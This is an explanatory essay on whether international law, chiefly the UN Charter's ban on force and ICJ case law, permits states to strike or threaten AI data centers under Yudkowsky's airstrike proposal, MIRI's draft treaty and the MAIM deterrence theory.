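# Legal bases claimed in proposals to strike noncompliant AI data centers

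## The ban on force and the grounds for an exception

Several proposals for stopping the development of dangerous artificial intelligence would, as a last resort, have one state destroy a data center on another state's territory. In 2023 the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs, enforced by airstrikes if necessary. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence theory from 2025, rival states would threaten to sabotage or strike one another's projects so that none of them tries to gain dominance. Other proposals would create an AI inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks whether states divert nuclear material to weapons. Any such plan has to address what happens when a state refuses to admit inspectors.

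Data centers are the target because training the most capable AI models takes thousands of specialized chips working together for weeks or months, and a building that holds them is large, hot and hard to hide. The building usually stands on the territory of a sovereign state, which international law generally bans other states from bombing, except on a short list of grounds. The legality of a strike therefore depends on whether one of those grounds fits the facts.

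### A running example

A private company in State B owns a cluster of 10,000 AI chips and the building that houses it. The company is using the cluster for a training run that a treaty forbids. State A is a party to the treaty and wants to destroy the cluster with missiles fired from aircraft. It would land no troops and keep no territory. State B has not attacked anyone, and its armed forces do not use the cluster.

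The legal position changes with B's identity, so B appears in four versions:

- B is a party to the treaty, meaning that it has accepted the treaty and still belongs to it.
- B joined and later withdrew, which makes it a non-party again.
- B never joined.
- B is a permanent member of the United Nations Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States), inside the treaty or outside it.

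### What the ban covers

Article 2(4) of the Charter of the United Nations, the 1945 treaty that founded the organization, prohibits the "threat or use of force" by members against another state's "territorial integrity or political independence", or "in any other manner inconsistent with the Purposes of the United Nations". "Use of force" is therefore a legal term for conduct by one state against another that Article 2(4) prohibits.

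The same ban exists in customary law, the unwritten law that grows out of what states do and accept as binding. The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, confirmed this in 1986 when it decided Nicaragua's case against the United States. The court added that a state that defends its use of force by claiming an exception confirms the rule, whether or not the exception applies. A long record of bombings followed by claims of self-defense therefore does not show that the ban has lapsed.

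In Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, "force" means armed force. Russell Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, bases this reading on the wording of other Charter articles and the drafting history, and he treats physical harm to people or property as the uncontested case. Scholars disagree over whether a state must intend to use force to breach Article 2(4), but their dispute concerns accidents and malfunctions. If state A aims a missile at state B's cluster and hits it, the strike counts as force under every version of the test.

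The ban appears to cover the example even though the building is private, which is one of three features that might seem to exclude it. Article 2(4) protects states, and its text makes no exception for property on their territory that belongs to somebody else. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a third in Bahrain suffered damage soon afterwards. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, an analysis by specialists in the law of war, treats the wider bombardment as the start of an armed conflict between Iran and the two host states, despite Amazon's ownership of the data centers. The analysis deliberately leaves Article 2(4) aside, so it supports this reading only indirectly, but it is hard to see how a bombardment could start an armed conflict between two states without being force by one against the other.

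The strike is also small, hitting one building on one night. Scholars disagree about whether Article 2(4) has a minimum threshold. Some hold that it covers all force, however slight, and Buchan counts the international lawyer Tom Ruys among them. Buchan thinks this trivializes the rule and would apply it only to sufficiently serious cases, judged by factors such as the attack's duration, the target's nature and location, the weapons used and the extent of the damage. Demolishing a building with 10,000 chips inside would very probably fall under Article 2(4) on either view. If the aircraft flew over and dropped nothing, Buchan would not count that as force at all, though an unauthorized military overflight still infringes B's sovereignty.

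The Nicaragua case involved attacks on about the same scale as a strike on a data center. The International Court of Justice held, by twelve votes to three, that the United States had broken the ban through a series of separate attacks in 1983 and 1984. The court listed them by place and date, including two on Puerto Sandino, one on Corinto, one on the naval base at Potosí, and attacks on patrol boats on 28 and 30 March 1984. None was an invasion, and the judges did not ask whether any of them was large enough to fall under the ban. The attacks did belong to a longer campaign, however, which makes the list somewhat weaker authority for a single isolated raid.

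A's lawyers could argue that the strike leaves B's "territorial integrity" and "political independence" untouched, because A takes no territory and B's borders and government survive. The second part of Article 2(4) makes this argument difficult, and so does the Nicaragua ruling, which went against the United States even though it had annexed no territory.

An older case is closer in spirit to A's situation. In October 1946 two British warships struck mines in the Corfu Channel, inside Albanian waters. Albania refused to let Britain sweep the channel on its own terms, and Britain went ahead in November under the guard of an aircraft carrier and cruisers. It pleaded extreme urgency, arguing that somebody had to secure the mines as evidence before they disappeared. The International Court of Justice's *Judgment of 9 April 1949* (1949) rejected both forms of this defense, intervention to collect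 evidence and self-help. The judges called the supposed right of intervention a "policy of force" that could have no place in international law "whatever be the present defects in international organization", and observed that in practice only the most powerful states would exercise it. They counted Albania's bad behavior as an extenuating circumstance but still found that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty. The passage rests on sovereignty and does not name Article 2(4), so it does not settle the meaning of "force". It does establish that urgency, good motives and a prompt departure are not enough to make an uninvited military operation lawful.

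### Two exceptions, and consent

The Charter of the United Nations contains two exceptions to its ban on force that matter today. The first is authorization by the Security Council. Under Article 39, the Council determines whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Article 41 lets it order measures short of armed force, such as cutting economic relations and communications. If the Council considers that those measures would be inadequate, or have proved inadequate, Article 42 allows action by air, sea or land forces. The Council has no army, so in practice it authorizes willing states to act, usually with the phrase "all necessary means". Authorization needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any permanent member can veto it.

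Self-defense is the second exception. Article 51 preserves an "inherent right" of individual or collective self-defense "if an armed attack occurs" against a member state. The right lasts until the Council has taken the measures necessary to maintain peace, and a state that relies on it must report to the Council immediately. Customary law also requires the response to be necessary and proportionate. It is disputed whether a state may strike before an imminent attack begins. The International Court of Justice expressly took no view on this question in 1986 because neither side had raised it.

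Consent by the territorial state differs from an exception such as self-defense, which justifies force against an unwilling state. If the consent is valid, there is no breach to justify. Suppose that the company in B ignores an order from B's own government to shut the cluster down, and the government asks A to destroy it. A's missiles then land on B's territory, but A is not using force *against* B. The request must, however, come from someone with the authority to make it. The judges in the Nicaragua case accepted that a government may invite foreign intervention but denied that an opposition group may, since otherwise any state could intervene anywhere by finding someone to invite it.

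Consent is complicated by the ban's status as a peremptory norm (*jus cogens*), a rule of international law that states cannot contract out of. A treaty that conflicts with such a norm is void. In 1966 the International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, called the Charter's law on the use of force a conspicuous example of a peremptory norm. The International Court of Justice quoted that description in 1986, and noted that Nicaragua had adopted the same language and that the United States had cited scholars who did. So A and its allies cannot agree among themselves that Article 2(4) no longer protects outside states that train forbidden models. B can consent to a particular operation on its territory, but it cannot waive the rule itself. It is less clear how far a treaty signed years in advance can substitute for such consent, and if B is a party to the treaty, much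 of the case against it depends on the answer.

Breach of a treaty is not among the grounds for an exception. In the Nicaragua case, the United States Congress had accused the Nicaraguan government of breaking solemn commitments about how it would govern. The judges found no binding commitment, and held that even if one had existed, breaking it could not have justified force against a sovereign state. That ruling concerned promises about domestic politics, and a ban on dangerous AI training is arguably more serious, but A would have to show why its treaty should be treated differently.

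### Force and armed attack

Article 2(4) prohibits the "use of force," but the right of self-defense under Article 51 is triggered by an "armed attack," which is a graver form of force. A state can therefore be the victim of unlawful force and still have no right to respond with force under Article 51.

The Nicaragua judgment is the leading authority on this gap. In the early 1980s the United States armed, trained and paid the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. It also mined Nicaraguan waters and attacked ports and oil installations. It pleaded collective self-defense on behalf of Nicaragua's neighbors, chiefly El Salvador, whose own rebels had allegedly received Nicaraguan weapons. To answer the plea, the International Court of Justice had to decide what counts as an armed attack, and its findings across the case make a rough ladder:

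| Conduct | Classification in customary law |
|---|---|
| Trade embargo, cuts to aid and import quotas | Neither force nor unlawful intervention |
| Paying rebels in another state | Unlawful intervention, but not force |
| Arming and training rebels | Threat or use of force, but not an armed attack |
| Sending armed bands across a border, on a scale comparable to an attack by regular troops | Armed attack |

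The judges distinguished an armed attack, the gravest use of force, from a "mere frontier incident" by the operation's "scale and effects", but gave no figure for scale or effects. Nicaragua's alleged arms shipments fell short even at their peak, so the American plea of self-defence failed. It would also have failed on necessity, because the American measures began months after El Salvador's army had repulsed the rebels' main offensive, when the worst danger had passed. Customary law also requires a state to declare itself the victim of an armed attack and ask for help before an ally may use force in its defence, and El Salvador had done neither at the time.

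The judges held that a state subjected to force short of an armed attack may take proportionate countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be unlawful, taken to press the wrongdoer to stop. They ruled out a forcible response by third states. They left open whether the direct victim may answer this lesser force with force, and lawyers still disagree.

A company training a model inside B does not obviously fit any of these categories, because nothing armed has crossed a border. A would need to explain how the training run amounts to an armed attack or is about to produce one. If A's regular armed forces fired missiles into B and destroyed a large facility, however, that would be a use of force and very plausibly an armed attack. If it were an armed attack, B would gain a right of self-defense against A.

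### Legality, targeting and wisdom

Public argument about bombing data centers tends to conflate three questions. The first is whether a state may use force at all, which Articles 2(4), 42 and 51 of the UN Charter address. The second is whether a particular data center may be attacked once fighting has begun. Under the law of armed conflict, attackers may aim only at military objectives, meaning objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction brings a definite military advantage. The third is whether the strike would be wise or morally right.

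Whether a state may use force and whether it may attack a particular target are separate legal questions, and the answers can differ. Just Security's analysts examined whether the Amazon buildings were military objectives without asking whether Iran had any right to bomb the Emirates or Bahrain, because the law of armed conflict binds aggressor and victim equally. A state acting in lawful self-defense can still violate that law by bombing a civilian data center, and hitting only military objectives does not make an aggressor's use of force lawful.

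Moral and political reasons for a strike, however strong, do not make it legal. Besides accusing Nicaragua of breaking its promises, American officials had accused it of totalitarianism, human rights abuses and excessive armament. The International Court of Justice declined to weigh the political charges as such. It held that force was not the appropriate way to secure respect for human rights, and that mining ports and destroying oil installations were incompatible with a strictly humanitarian aim. It also held that no rule limits a state's armaments except rules which that state has accepted, "by treaty or otherwise". If B never joined the treaty, it has a strong argument that the same is true of its chips. A may be right that the training run endangers everyone, and this may be an excellent reason to want the cluster gone. But for the strike to be lawful, A still has to justify it by consent,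 a Council decision or self-defense, or by one of the weaker pleas, such as necessity, that states fall back on when those three fail.

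## The 2023 call for airstrikes and the draft treaty that followed

Yudkowsky made his proposal in TIME magazine on 29 March 2023, in response to an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI training. He thought six months was far too short because making superhuman AI safe might well take thirty years. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries, and a ceiling on training computation that would fall as training methods improved. Governments would track all sales of GPUs, the chips used for training, and immediately make multinational agreements to prevent the work from moving abroad.

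Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence shows that "a country outside the agreement" is building a cluster, governments should fear a war less than a violation of the moratorium and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

The target here is a state that never joined the agreement or has left it. A treaty binds only the states that accept it, so the agreement cannot be the legal ground for bombing a state outside it. Yudkowsky named no other ground and did not mention the UN Charter, self-defense or the Security Council. Readers can easily miss this because he wrote of the moratorium "being violated", but a state outside a moratorium cannot violate it. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, makes the same mistake. In its summary of the article, signatories bomb a country "outside of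 the agreement" that "was in violation".

Yudkowsky would also have A act very early, while B is still building a cluster and before the chips have trained anything. In the running example, the forbidden run is already under way. His sentence also leaves out a member that cheats, the state against which an agreement would help A most.

### The clarifications and the critics

Yudkowsky also wanted diplomats to state explicitly that preventing extinction by AI ranks above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers would run some risk of such an exchange to stop large training runs. VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* took this to mean that the world should threaten to "nuke" countries that continue those runs. He rejected that reading on Twitter, writing that the strike would use conventional weapons and that the nuclear risk was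 that the other side might retaliate. The distinction matters a great deal politically but changes little in law, since a conventional missile strike on B's territory is already a use of force.

The follow-up also comes closest to a legal argument among the 2023 texts. Yudkowsky granted that most international agreements, such as the one on nuclear non-proliferation, bind only their signatories. He called it "extraordinary" for an alliance to declare its intent to strike a non-signatory, but cited Israel's 1981 bombing of Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor, as a precedent. (Israel justified that raid as self-defense, not as treaty enforcement.) He said he had never claimed that conventional treaties and diplomacy would solve the problem. He argued that a plan requiring every country's signature would be impossible, so a coalition of nuclear powers would have to be ready to act against states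 that refused. For example, if the United Kingdom, the United States and China came to believe that a large Russian GPU farm might kill everyone, he argued, they would not let Russia build it even if Russia were certain to answer with nuclear weapons.

He openly concedes that the policy is outside normal practice when he calls it "extraordinary," and the Charter has no exception for extraordinary policies. Russia is also the hardest case he could have chosen for B, because it can veto any Security Council decision to authorize the strike.

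Readers on internet forums had already noticed the difficulty. The user jacquesthibs (2023) posted excerpts on the day the article appeared, under its title, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, and a long argument followed there and elsewhere. One defender described the proposal as an international treaty "with teeth". A critic replied that it went considerably further, and quoted the words about a country outside the agreement. I think the critic was right, at least as a matter of law. Such a treaty penalizes members that break its terms. If A and forty allies agree to close their large clusters and B declines, B has made no promise, and if A bombed B, it would be enforcing a policy that only A and its allies had agreed to.

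The defenders have a serious moral answer. A superintelligence built in state B could kill people in state A, so B would endanger other states by opting out of the rule. Under international law, the Security Council can bind states that refuse to sign, but nobody in the exchange proposed using it.

Another commenter called the proposal too vague to assess and thought Yudkowsky should have worked out a detailed plan with policy experts before writing about airstrikes for millions of readers. Draft treaties provided that detail two years later.

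### Force that can be predicted and avoided

Yudkowsky returned to the subject after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Some of his opponents had argued that anyone who believes AI will kill everybody must favor such violence. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) answered that such attacks cannot work. If one company closes, others buy its chips, and if one researcher stops, another makes a different advance a few months later. He argued that only a worldwide ban would help, and acknowledged that it would require force.

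He did, however, distinguish lawful from unlawful force. In a well-run state, he wrote, official violence is "predictable and avoidable" and comes from a limited number of specially licensed sources. People who pay their taxes know that nobody will shoot them over taxes. He wanted the ban on superintelligence to work the same way. If North Korea stole chips and built an unmonitored data center, diplomats would warn that the site would be destroyed with conventional weapons unless North Korea shut it down.

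This account of lawfulness comes from political theory about the state's monopoly on violence. It is not the test in the UN Charter, though it reasonably explains why people prefer police to vigilantes. A government has authority to make tax law for its taxpayers, but the United States and China have no such authority over North Korea, and issuing a clear warning does not give it to them. If predictability were enough, any strong state could make its attacks legal by announcing its conditions first. Albania knew beforehand that Britain meant to sweep the Corfu Channel, and the International Court of Justice still found the sweep unlawful.

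One reader of the essay accepted that predictable punishment is better than chaotic revenge, but objected that Yudkowsky had assumed, without much argument, that states punish predictably and private persons take chaotic revenge. The reader pointed out that states can be capricious too, especially where governments are used to making exceptions to their own rules. The objection is stronger between states, because the state that issues the warning would also decide whether the state that received it had complied.

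The idea of specially licensed sources could be turned into a legal argument, since the Security Council is the closest thing states have to a body that issues such licenses. Yudkowsky does not make that argument in his essay. He calls the airstrike "state-sanctioned", but nearly every airstrike is, so the term does not identify a legal basis.

### What the draft treaty counts as a threat

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its website includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, whose drafters say they are neither policymakers nor "well-versed in international law". They offer the text as an illustration, expect real negotiators to split it into several treaties, and describe its numbers as guesses.

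The draft defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI with enough superhuman ability to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could establish that about a model that does not exist yet, so under Article II, AI development that breaks the treaty's training limits without authorization "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence".

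The draft treaty bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations in a run, and any further training of an existing model that uses more than 10²³. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need advance reporting and approval, and smaller runs are unrestricted. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be housed in a declared and monitored facility.

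The two rules complement each other. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them at full speed would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. If the 10,000 chips in B's cluster are H100s, they would reach that total in about 28 hours at full speed, or a little over two days at half speed.

10²⁴ FLOP is a low limit. Companies have passed it many times, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much. The drafters chose a cautious figure because nobody knows which scale is dangerous and because better methods produce more capable models with the same computation. That caution is sensible in a regulatory limit, but it makes the figure much less convincing as proof of B's aims. Under this presumption, a company that repeated DeepSeek's work would count as aiming at superintelligence, whatever it intended, and the draft contains no procedure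 for rebutting the presumption.

Only parties have agreed to the presumption. A non-party also cannot get authorization, because Article I reserves supervised AI work and the chips for it to parties. Any run above the limit on a non-party's territory is therefore unauthorized by definition.

### Article XII

The presumption matters because Article XII covers "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizure of chip clusters and military action to destroy AI hardware. The drafters base these actions on Article 51 of the UN Charter. They write that states have a right to self-defense, which "may require pre-emptive actions" to stop ASI from being developed because of the "scale and speed" of the threat.

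The first of these statements is correct, but it omits the Charter's condition for self-defense, that an armed attack occurs. The second goes further than the ordinary argument for anticipatory self-defense, which concerns an attack that has not begun but is imminent. Article XII applies to a state that "imminently intends to conduct activities aimed at" ASI, so the research has to be imminent, but the catastrophe might follow years later or never. This looks like what international law calls preventive force, which most states and scholars regard as unlawful. The main question about self-defense against an AI project is whether Article 51 can be read to permit such force.

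After invoking self-defense, the drafters add a second legal theory by writing that Article XII "authorizes" Protective Actions, as though the permission came from the treaty. A state that already has a right of self-defense needs no permission from the other parties. If it has no such right, the other parties can at most give permission on their own behalf, not on behalf of a target state that hasn't signed. MIRI's *Summary* of the later version keeps both theories, describing the agreement in one place as acknowledging states' right to carry out targeted strikes and in another as authorizing the strikes.

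Under the draft treaty, any party may decide on its own to strike when there is "credible evidence" against a state or other actor, "whether a Party or a non-Party". Nobody else has to find the evidence credible first. The draft also repeats a mistake from the TIME article by requiring evidence of activities "in violation of" the treaty's articles even when the suspect never accepted them.

Protective Actions are supposed to be a last resort, after sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council, most of which raise no problem under the ban on force. But parties need not try these measures first in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". B's cluster can cross the training limit in about two days. Under Article XI, a party accused of cheating has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, so the forbidden run could exceed the limit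 before the explanation was due. A could probably call almost any large training run time-sensitive.

A also does not need the Security Council to agree to the appeal, and nothing in Article XII stops A from striking after the Council has refused. Under the Charter, by contrast, a state without a claim of self-defense must have the Council's authorization to strike.

The draft treaty includes some safeguards against abuse. It requires force to be necessary and proportionate, and forbids using it to annex territory or change a regime. The acting state must publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. This resembles the duty to report to the Security Council under Article 51 of the UN Charter, but the state may delay the statement until "security permits", and no clause requires the state to send it to the Council. The draft also doesn't mention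 the Charter's rule that self-defense gives way once the Council has taken the necessary measures.

Perhaps the most unusual provision is a promise not to retaliate. Parties agree not to treat a "measured" Protective Action as provocation, aggression or a justification for force, and not to answer it with reprisals or sanctions. Suppose that B is a party and A's missiles have just hit the cluster. B has promised not to retaliate if the strike met the treaty's requirements, but the treaty's review body will assess that only afterwards. B's government would have to decide immediately whether the strike was a lawful Protective Action or an armed attack. Whether a state can give up so much in advance is a question about consent and peremptory norms. If B never joined the treaty, it keeps whatever right of self-defense the attack gives it.

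Leaving does not help B much. Under Article XV, a party may withdraw on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. It must spend those months handing over or disabling its large clusters under supervision, and after leaving it "remains subject to Protective Actions" if credible evidence points to work on ASI. The draft explicitly describes such a state as a non-party, so the treaty's most severe clause is meant to apply even after the membership on which it was based has ended.

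### A council without a veto

The treaty's agency, the International Superintelligence Agency, would have an Executive Council much like the UN Security Council, with five seats for the Security Council's permanent members and ten for elected states. Each member would have one vote, and none would have a veto. A majority would decide most questions, including whether to order an inspection at short notice.

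This body could find against a great power, which the Security Council cannot do over that power's veto. If B is China and China has joined the treaty, a majority could conclude that it had broken the treaty and recommend Protective Actions. But the recommendation would have no force under Chapter VII of the Charter, even if the body's membership closely follows the Security Council's. A might find it useful as evidence that many states shared its view of the facts, but to strike lawfully it would still need consent, a valid claim of self-defense or Security Council authorization.

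The agency's Director-General can also change the training limits immediately when delay would be a security risk. The change lasts 30 days unless the Executive Council extends it. Because breaking the limits triggers the presumption about ASI, one official could change which training makes a state a possible target.

### The version of November 2025

MIRI's researchers soon published a longer version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It keeps the fifteen articles and most of the wording but drops the disclaimer about international law from the introduction to the text. The researchers call it an agreement instead of a treaty, though a text's name does not determine whether it is legally binding.

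| Provision | Book's draft | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis for strikes | Article 51 and pre-emption | The same |
| Who may strike | Any party, on credible evidence | The same |
| Training and cluster limits | 10²⁴ FLOP; 16 H100-equivalents | The same, plus a limit on chip memory |
| Executive Council | 15 states, by majority | At first the United States and China, by consensus |
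| Inspections at short notice | Majority of the Council | Consensus of the Council |
| Review of a strike | Council, reporting to all parties | Council alone |
| Amendments | No party may object | Consensus of the Council |
| States that have withdrawn | Still subject to strikes | The same |

The legal claim is therefore unchanged, but the control over its use is weaker. A party still needs no approval before it launches an airstrike, and either Council member can block a decision, presumably including a finding that it has broken the agreement or that its own airstrike was unnecessary. If A is the United States and B a small country, the review that might restrain A depends on A's own vote, whereas in the book's draft the other members could outvote it.

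Scher and colleagues have practical reasons for this design. The two countries lead the field, neither trusts the other, and they are unlikely to join an agreement that lets a majority of other states overrule them. The change may make the agreement easier to sign, but it also makes a strike harder to present as the judgment of the international community.

The notes to the draft treaty cite several precedents for Article XII. One is Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which they present as a case in which international law codifies protective action by states, but the power they describe belongs to the Security Council, and a single state cannot exercise it alone. The notes also list Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the 1998 bombing of Iraq after it obstructed weapons inspectors. These events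 show that governments will use force against programs they fear. The drafters say that precedent shows a plan can be carried out, not that it will be effective, and precedent also does not show that the plan is lawful.

North Korea is a more awkward precedent for pursuing states that have withdrawn from a treaty. It left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and the Security Council then imposed sanctions in Resolution 1718 but did not authorize airstrikes. The Council's power to act came from North Korea's continuing membership in the United Nations, not its old treaty promises. Scher and colleagues come close to conceding this when they write that a withdrawing state forgoes its right to AI infrastructure "in the eyes of all parties".

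They put military action in writing, though similar agreements usually leave it unsaid, because they argue that explicit terms deter violations better and allow the text to set limits on abuse. This is a good argument for clarity, but explicit terms also make it much harder for A's lawyers to describe the strike afterwards as something other than a planned use of force.

### The defensive coalition

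MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025), an essay published the same month, likens the agreement to a "defensive military coalition" of rivals who join forces against an urgent common threat, as Athens and Sparta did against Persia, or the Western Allies and the Soviet Union did against Nazi Germany. The essay favors this comparison over nuclear non-proliferation, which tries to keep existing weapons out of the wrong hands, because MIRI wants to prevent anyone, including superpowers, from building ASI.

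The essay distinguishes such coalitions, which defeat a threat, from alliances like NATO, which deter one. The author expects some governments and companies to want superintelligence too badly for deterrence to work. This view is hard to reconcile with that of Scher and colleagues, who call Article XII part of a "deterrence regime" at the core of their agreement. If the essay is right, the coalition should expect to use force at some point, which makes the legal basis for doing so more important.

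The comparison is quite persuasive as an explanation of why the United States and China might cooperate. It has a serious weakness as a legal argument, because collective self-defense depends on an armed attack. Persia and Germany had sent armies across borders, but B has attacked nobody, and its government may not even want a superintelligence. The essay admits that AI is not an external threat in the way a hostile state is, and suggests picturing a "country of geniuses in a data center" as the foreign enemy. But that country has no territory of its own, so A's missiles would land in B.

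## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and the legality of threats

The theory of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google), and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI). They took the name from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which a superpower that launched a nuclear attack could expect to be destroyed in return. Under MAIM, a state that tries to build an AI strong enough to dominate other states can expect them to wreck the project before it succeeds. The theory does not require a treaty or a coalition.

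If Mutual Assured AI Malfunction works, the prospect of sabotage deters every state and no bombing takes place. The legal problem therefore arises earlier than it does for Yudkowsky's airstrike, when a state makes the threat. Deterrence depends on threats, and Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten force as well as to use it.

### The argument and the escalation ladder

If State B's government backs the company in the running example and hopes that its cluster will produce a superintelligence, State A has two outcomes to fear. The company could lose control of the system, which would harm A along with everyone else, or it could keep control, which would give B the means to overpower A. Reducing one danger tends to increase the other, since skilled engineers in B make an accident less likely but B's dominance more likely. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang conclude that a state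 concerned for its survival has reason to stop such a project whatever its rival intends. B would reason the same way about a project in A.

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a project is destabilizing if it is a bid for dominance that endangers other states. This strategic test does not match the training limits in the draft treaty. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would exceed the treaty's limit tenfold but might threaten no government. B has signed nothing, so it could alarm all its rivals without breaking any promise. A judges for itself whether B's project is destabilizing, based on whatever its intelligence services can find out, and does not need a council to agree.

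The possible responses begin with espionage. Once A knows what B is building, it can covertly sabotage the work, for instance by recruiting an insider to tamper with the training data or by having hackers degrade the run so that the finished model performs poorly. If that fails, A can openly launch cyberattacks on the data center's cooling system or on nearby power plants. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write that some leaders "may contemplate" missile or bomb strikes if these measures falter, but think that such strikes will probably be unnecessary. Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the theory for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists energy infrastructure and computing hardware as possible targets of such strikes.

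International law classifies the steps on this ladder differently. Spying on B's cluster is not a use of force, while a missile strike plainly is. Whether covert sabotage or a cyberattack counts as one is harder to settle and depends largely on the damage it does.

Leaders who favored a missile strike would argue that letting one actor risk dominating or destroying the world is worse than bombing a data center. They might be right, but the striking state's lawyers would still have to connect the training run to an armed attack.

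### Description and recommendation

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang present MAIM as an account of how states will behave, and they deny in a question-and-answer section of their paper that they advocate attacks. Delaney also reads them as forecasting that great powers will forcibly stop rivals from racing to superintelligence. People who predict that states will use force do not have to show that it would be lawful. Article 2(4) binds states, so private citizens cannot breach it by publishing a paper.

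This defense covers much of the theory, but not its advice to governments. The authors think MAIM could be stable only if states work to maintain it, and they recommend "clearly communicated escalation ladders", data centers built far from cities, and more transparency about what happens inside them. Remote sites and transparency break no law, but communicating an escalation ladder requires a government to tell its rivals in advance, clearly enough to be believed, which projects it would attack and how. When A's foreign minister does this, she is announcing what A will do to B, not describing how states behave.

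One early reader complained that the paper kept presenting what its authors wanted as inevitable, which looked like an attempt at a self-fulfilling prophecy. I think this objection is fair, particularly to the ladder. Governments that read that sabotage is inevitable will prepare for it, and each side will then see the other's preparations as confirming the forecast.

The wording also varies in ways that matter legally. In the paper's summary, states seeking to survive "may threaten to sabotage destabilizing AI projects". In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a version of the same summary posted on an internet forum, they "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects". The second version describes sabotage itself rather than the threat of it. It also covers more targets, since a project can compete with a state's own without destabilizing anything. The word "preventively" adds a further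 legal problem, because preventive force is the hardest kind to defend.

### When a signal becomes a threat

The leading statement of the law on threats is the International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion, which the UN General Assembly requested, on whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. In paragraph 47, the court observed that states sometimes signal that they would use force if certain events occur, and said that whether such a signal is a threat under Article 2(4) depends on various factors. But if the force itself would be illegal "for whatever reason", the threat to use it is illegal too. The court added that no state, including those that defended nuclear deterrence, had argued otherwise.

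In paragraph 48, the judges considered some states' argument that merely possessing nuclear weapons is an unlawful threat. They accepted that possession may suggest a readiness to use the weapons, and that deterrence works only if the intention to use them is credible, but they did not conclude that deterrence is therefore unlawful. Its legality depends on whether the particular force envisaged would be directed against a state's territorial integrity or political independence or against the purposes of the United Nations, and, if a state meant it as defense, whether it would necessarily violate the requirements of necessity and proportionality.

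An advisory opinion does not bind states as a judgment binds the parties to a case, but this one is the usual starting point for assessing the legality of threats. Applied to MAIM, it means that A may threaten to bomb the cluster only if the bombing itself would be lawful, for instance because B's government had asked for it or the Security Council had authorized it. This holds even if the threat works and A never carries it out.

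One of the court's examples of an illegal threat closely resembles MAIM. The judges said it would be illegal to threaten force to make a state "follow or not follow certain political or economic paths", and training large AI models is at least an economic path. A would answer that it is concerned with superintelligence, a danger of a different order, and not with B's industrial policy. That might be a good answer, but it amounts to a claim of self-defense, and A would have to prove that it meets the requirements for one.

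The law is less clear on how definite a signal must be. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice was not satisfied that American military maneuvers near Nicaragua's borders amounted, in the circumstances, to an unlawful threat. In 2007 an arbitral tribunal took a stricter view of a smaller incident. In June 2000 Surinamese navy boats had approached an oil rig that a Canadian company was using under a license from Guyana, in waters that both countries claimed. The sailors told the crew to take the rig away within twelve hours, or "the consequences will be yours", and the crew did so. The tribunal held that Suriname had unlawfully threatened force, although nobody had fired a shot and the sailors had not said what the consequences would be.

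The rig is a useful comparison for a data center. A private company was doing work that a neighboring state considered unlawful, and that state sent its armed forces to stop it. The tribunal rejected Suriname's claim that this was law enforcement, and A's claim would be even weaker because the data center would be on land that indisputably belongs to B.

Applied to MAIM, these rulings give roughly the following results.

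| What State A does | Likely position under Article 2(4) |
|---|---|
| A scholar or former official predicts that A will strike | No threat by A, since the speaker does not act for it |
| A warns that it will cut off chips or impose sanctions | No threat of force |
| A acquires the means to hit data centers and rehearses doing so | Usually no threat without something more |
| A's president calls B's project intolerable and says that all options are open | Uncertain; context matters, including what A's forces are doing |
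| A publishes a ladder on which training above a stated level leads to missiles | A threat, unlawful unless the strike would be lawful |
| A privately gives B 48 hours to shut the cluster down or lose it | A threat, on the same condition |
| A says that it will strike if the Security Council authorizes it | Lawful, because the strike would be |

The warning that Yudkowsky wanted diplomats to give North Korea would be the same kind of threat as the 48-hour ultimatum. Article XII of the draft treaty also states that parties may bomb states that never joined. If those strikes would be unlawful, the parties arguably breach Article 2(4) of the UN Charter by adopting the text, before anyone has built a forbidden cluster. A court might find the clause too abstract to be a threat because it names no country, but that doubt would disappear if a diplomat read it to a particular government.

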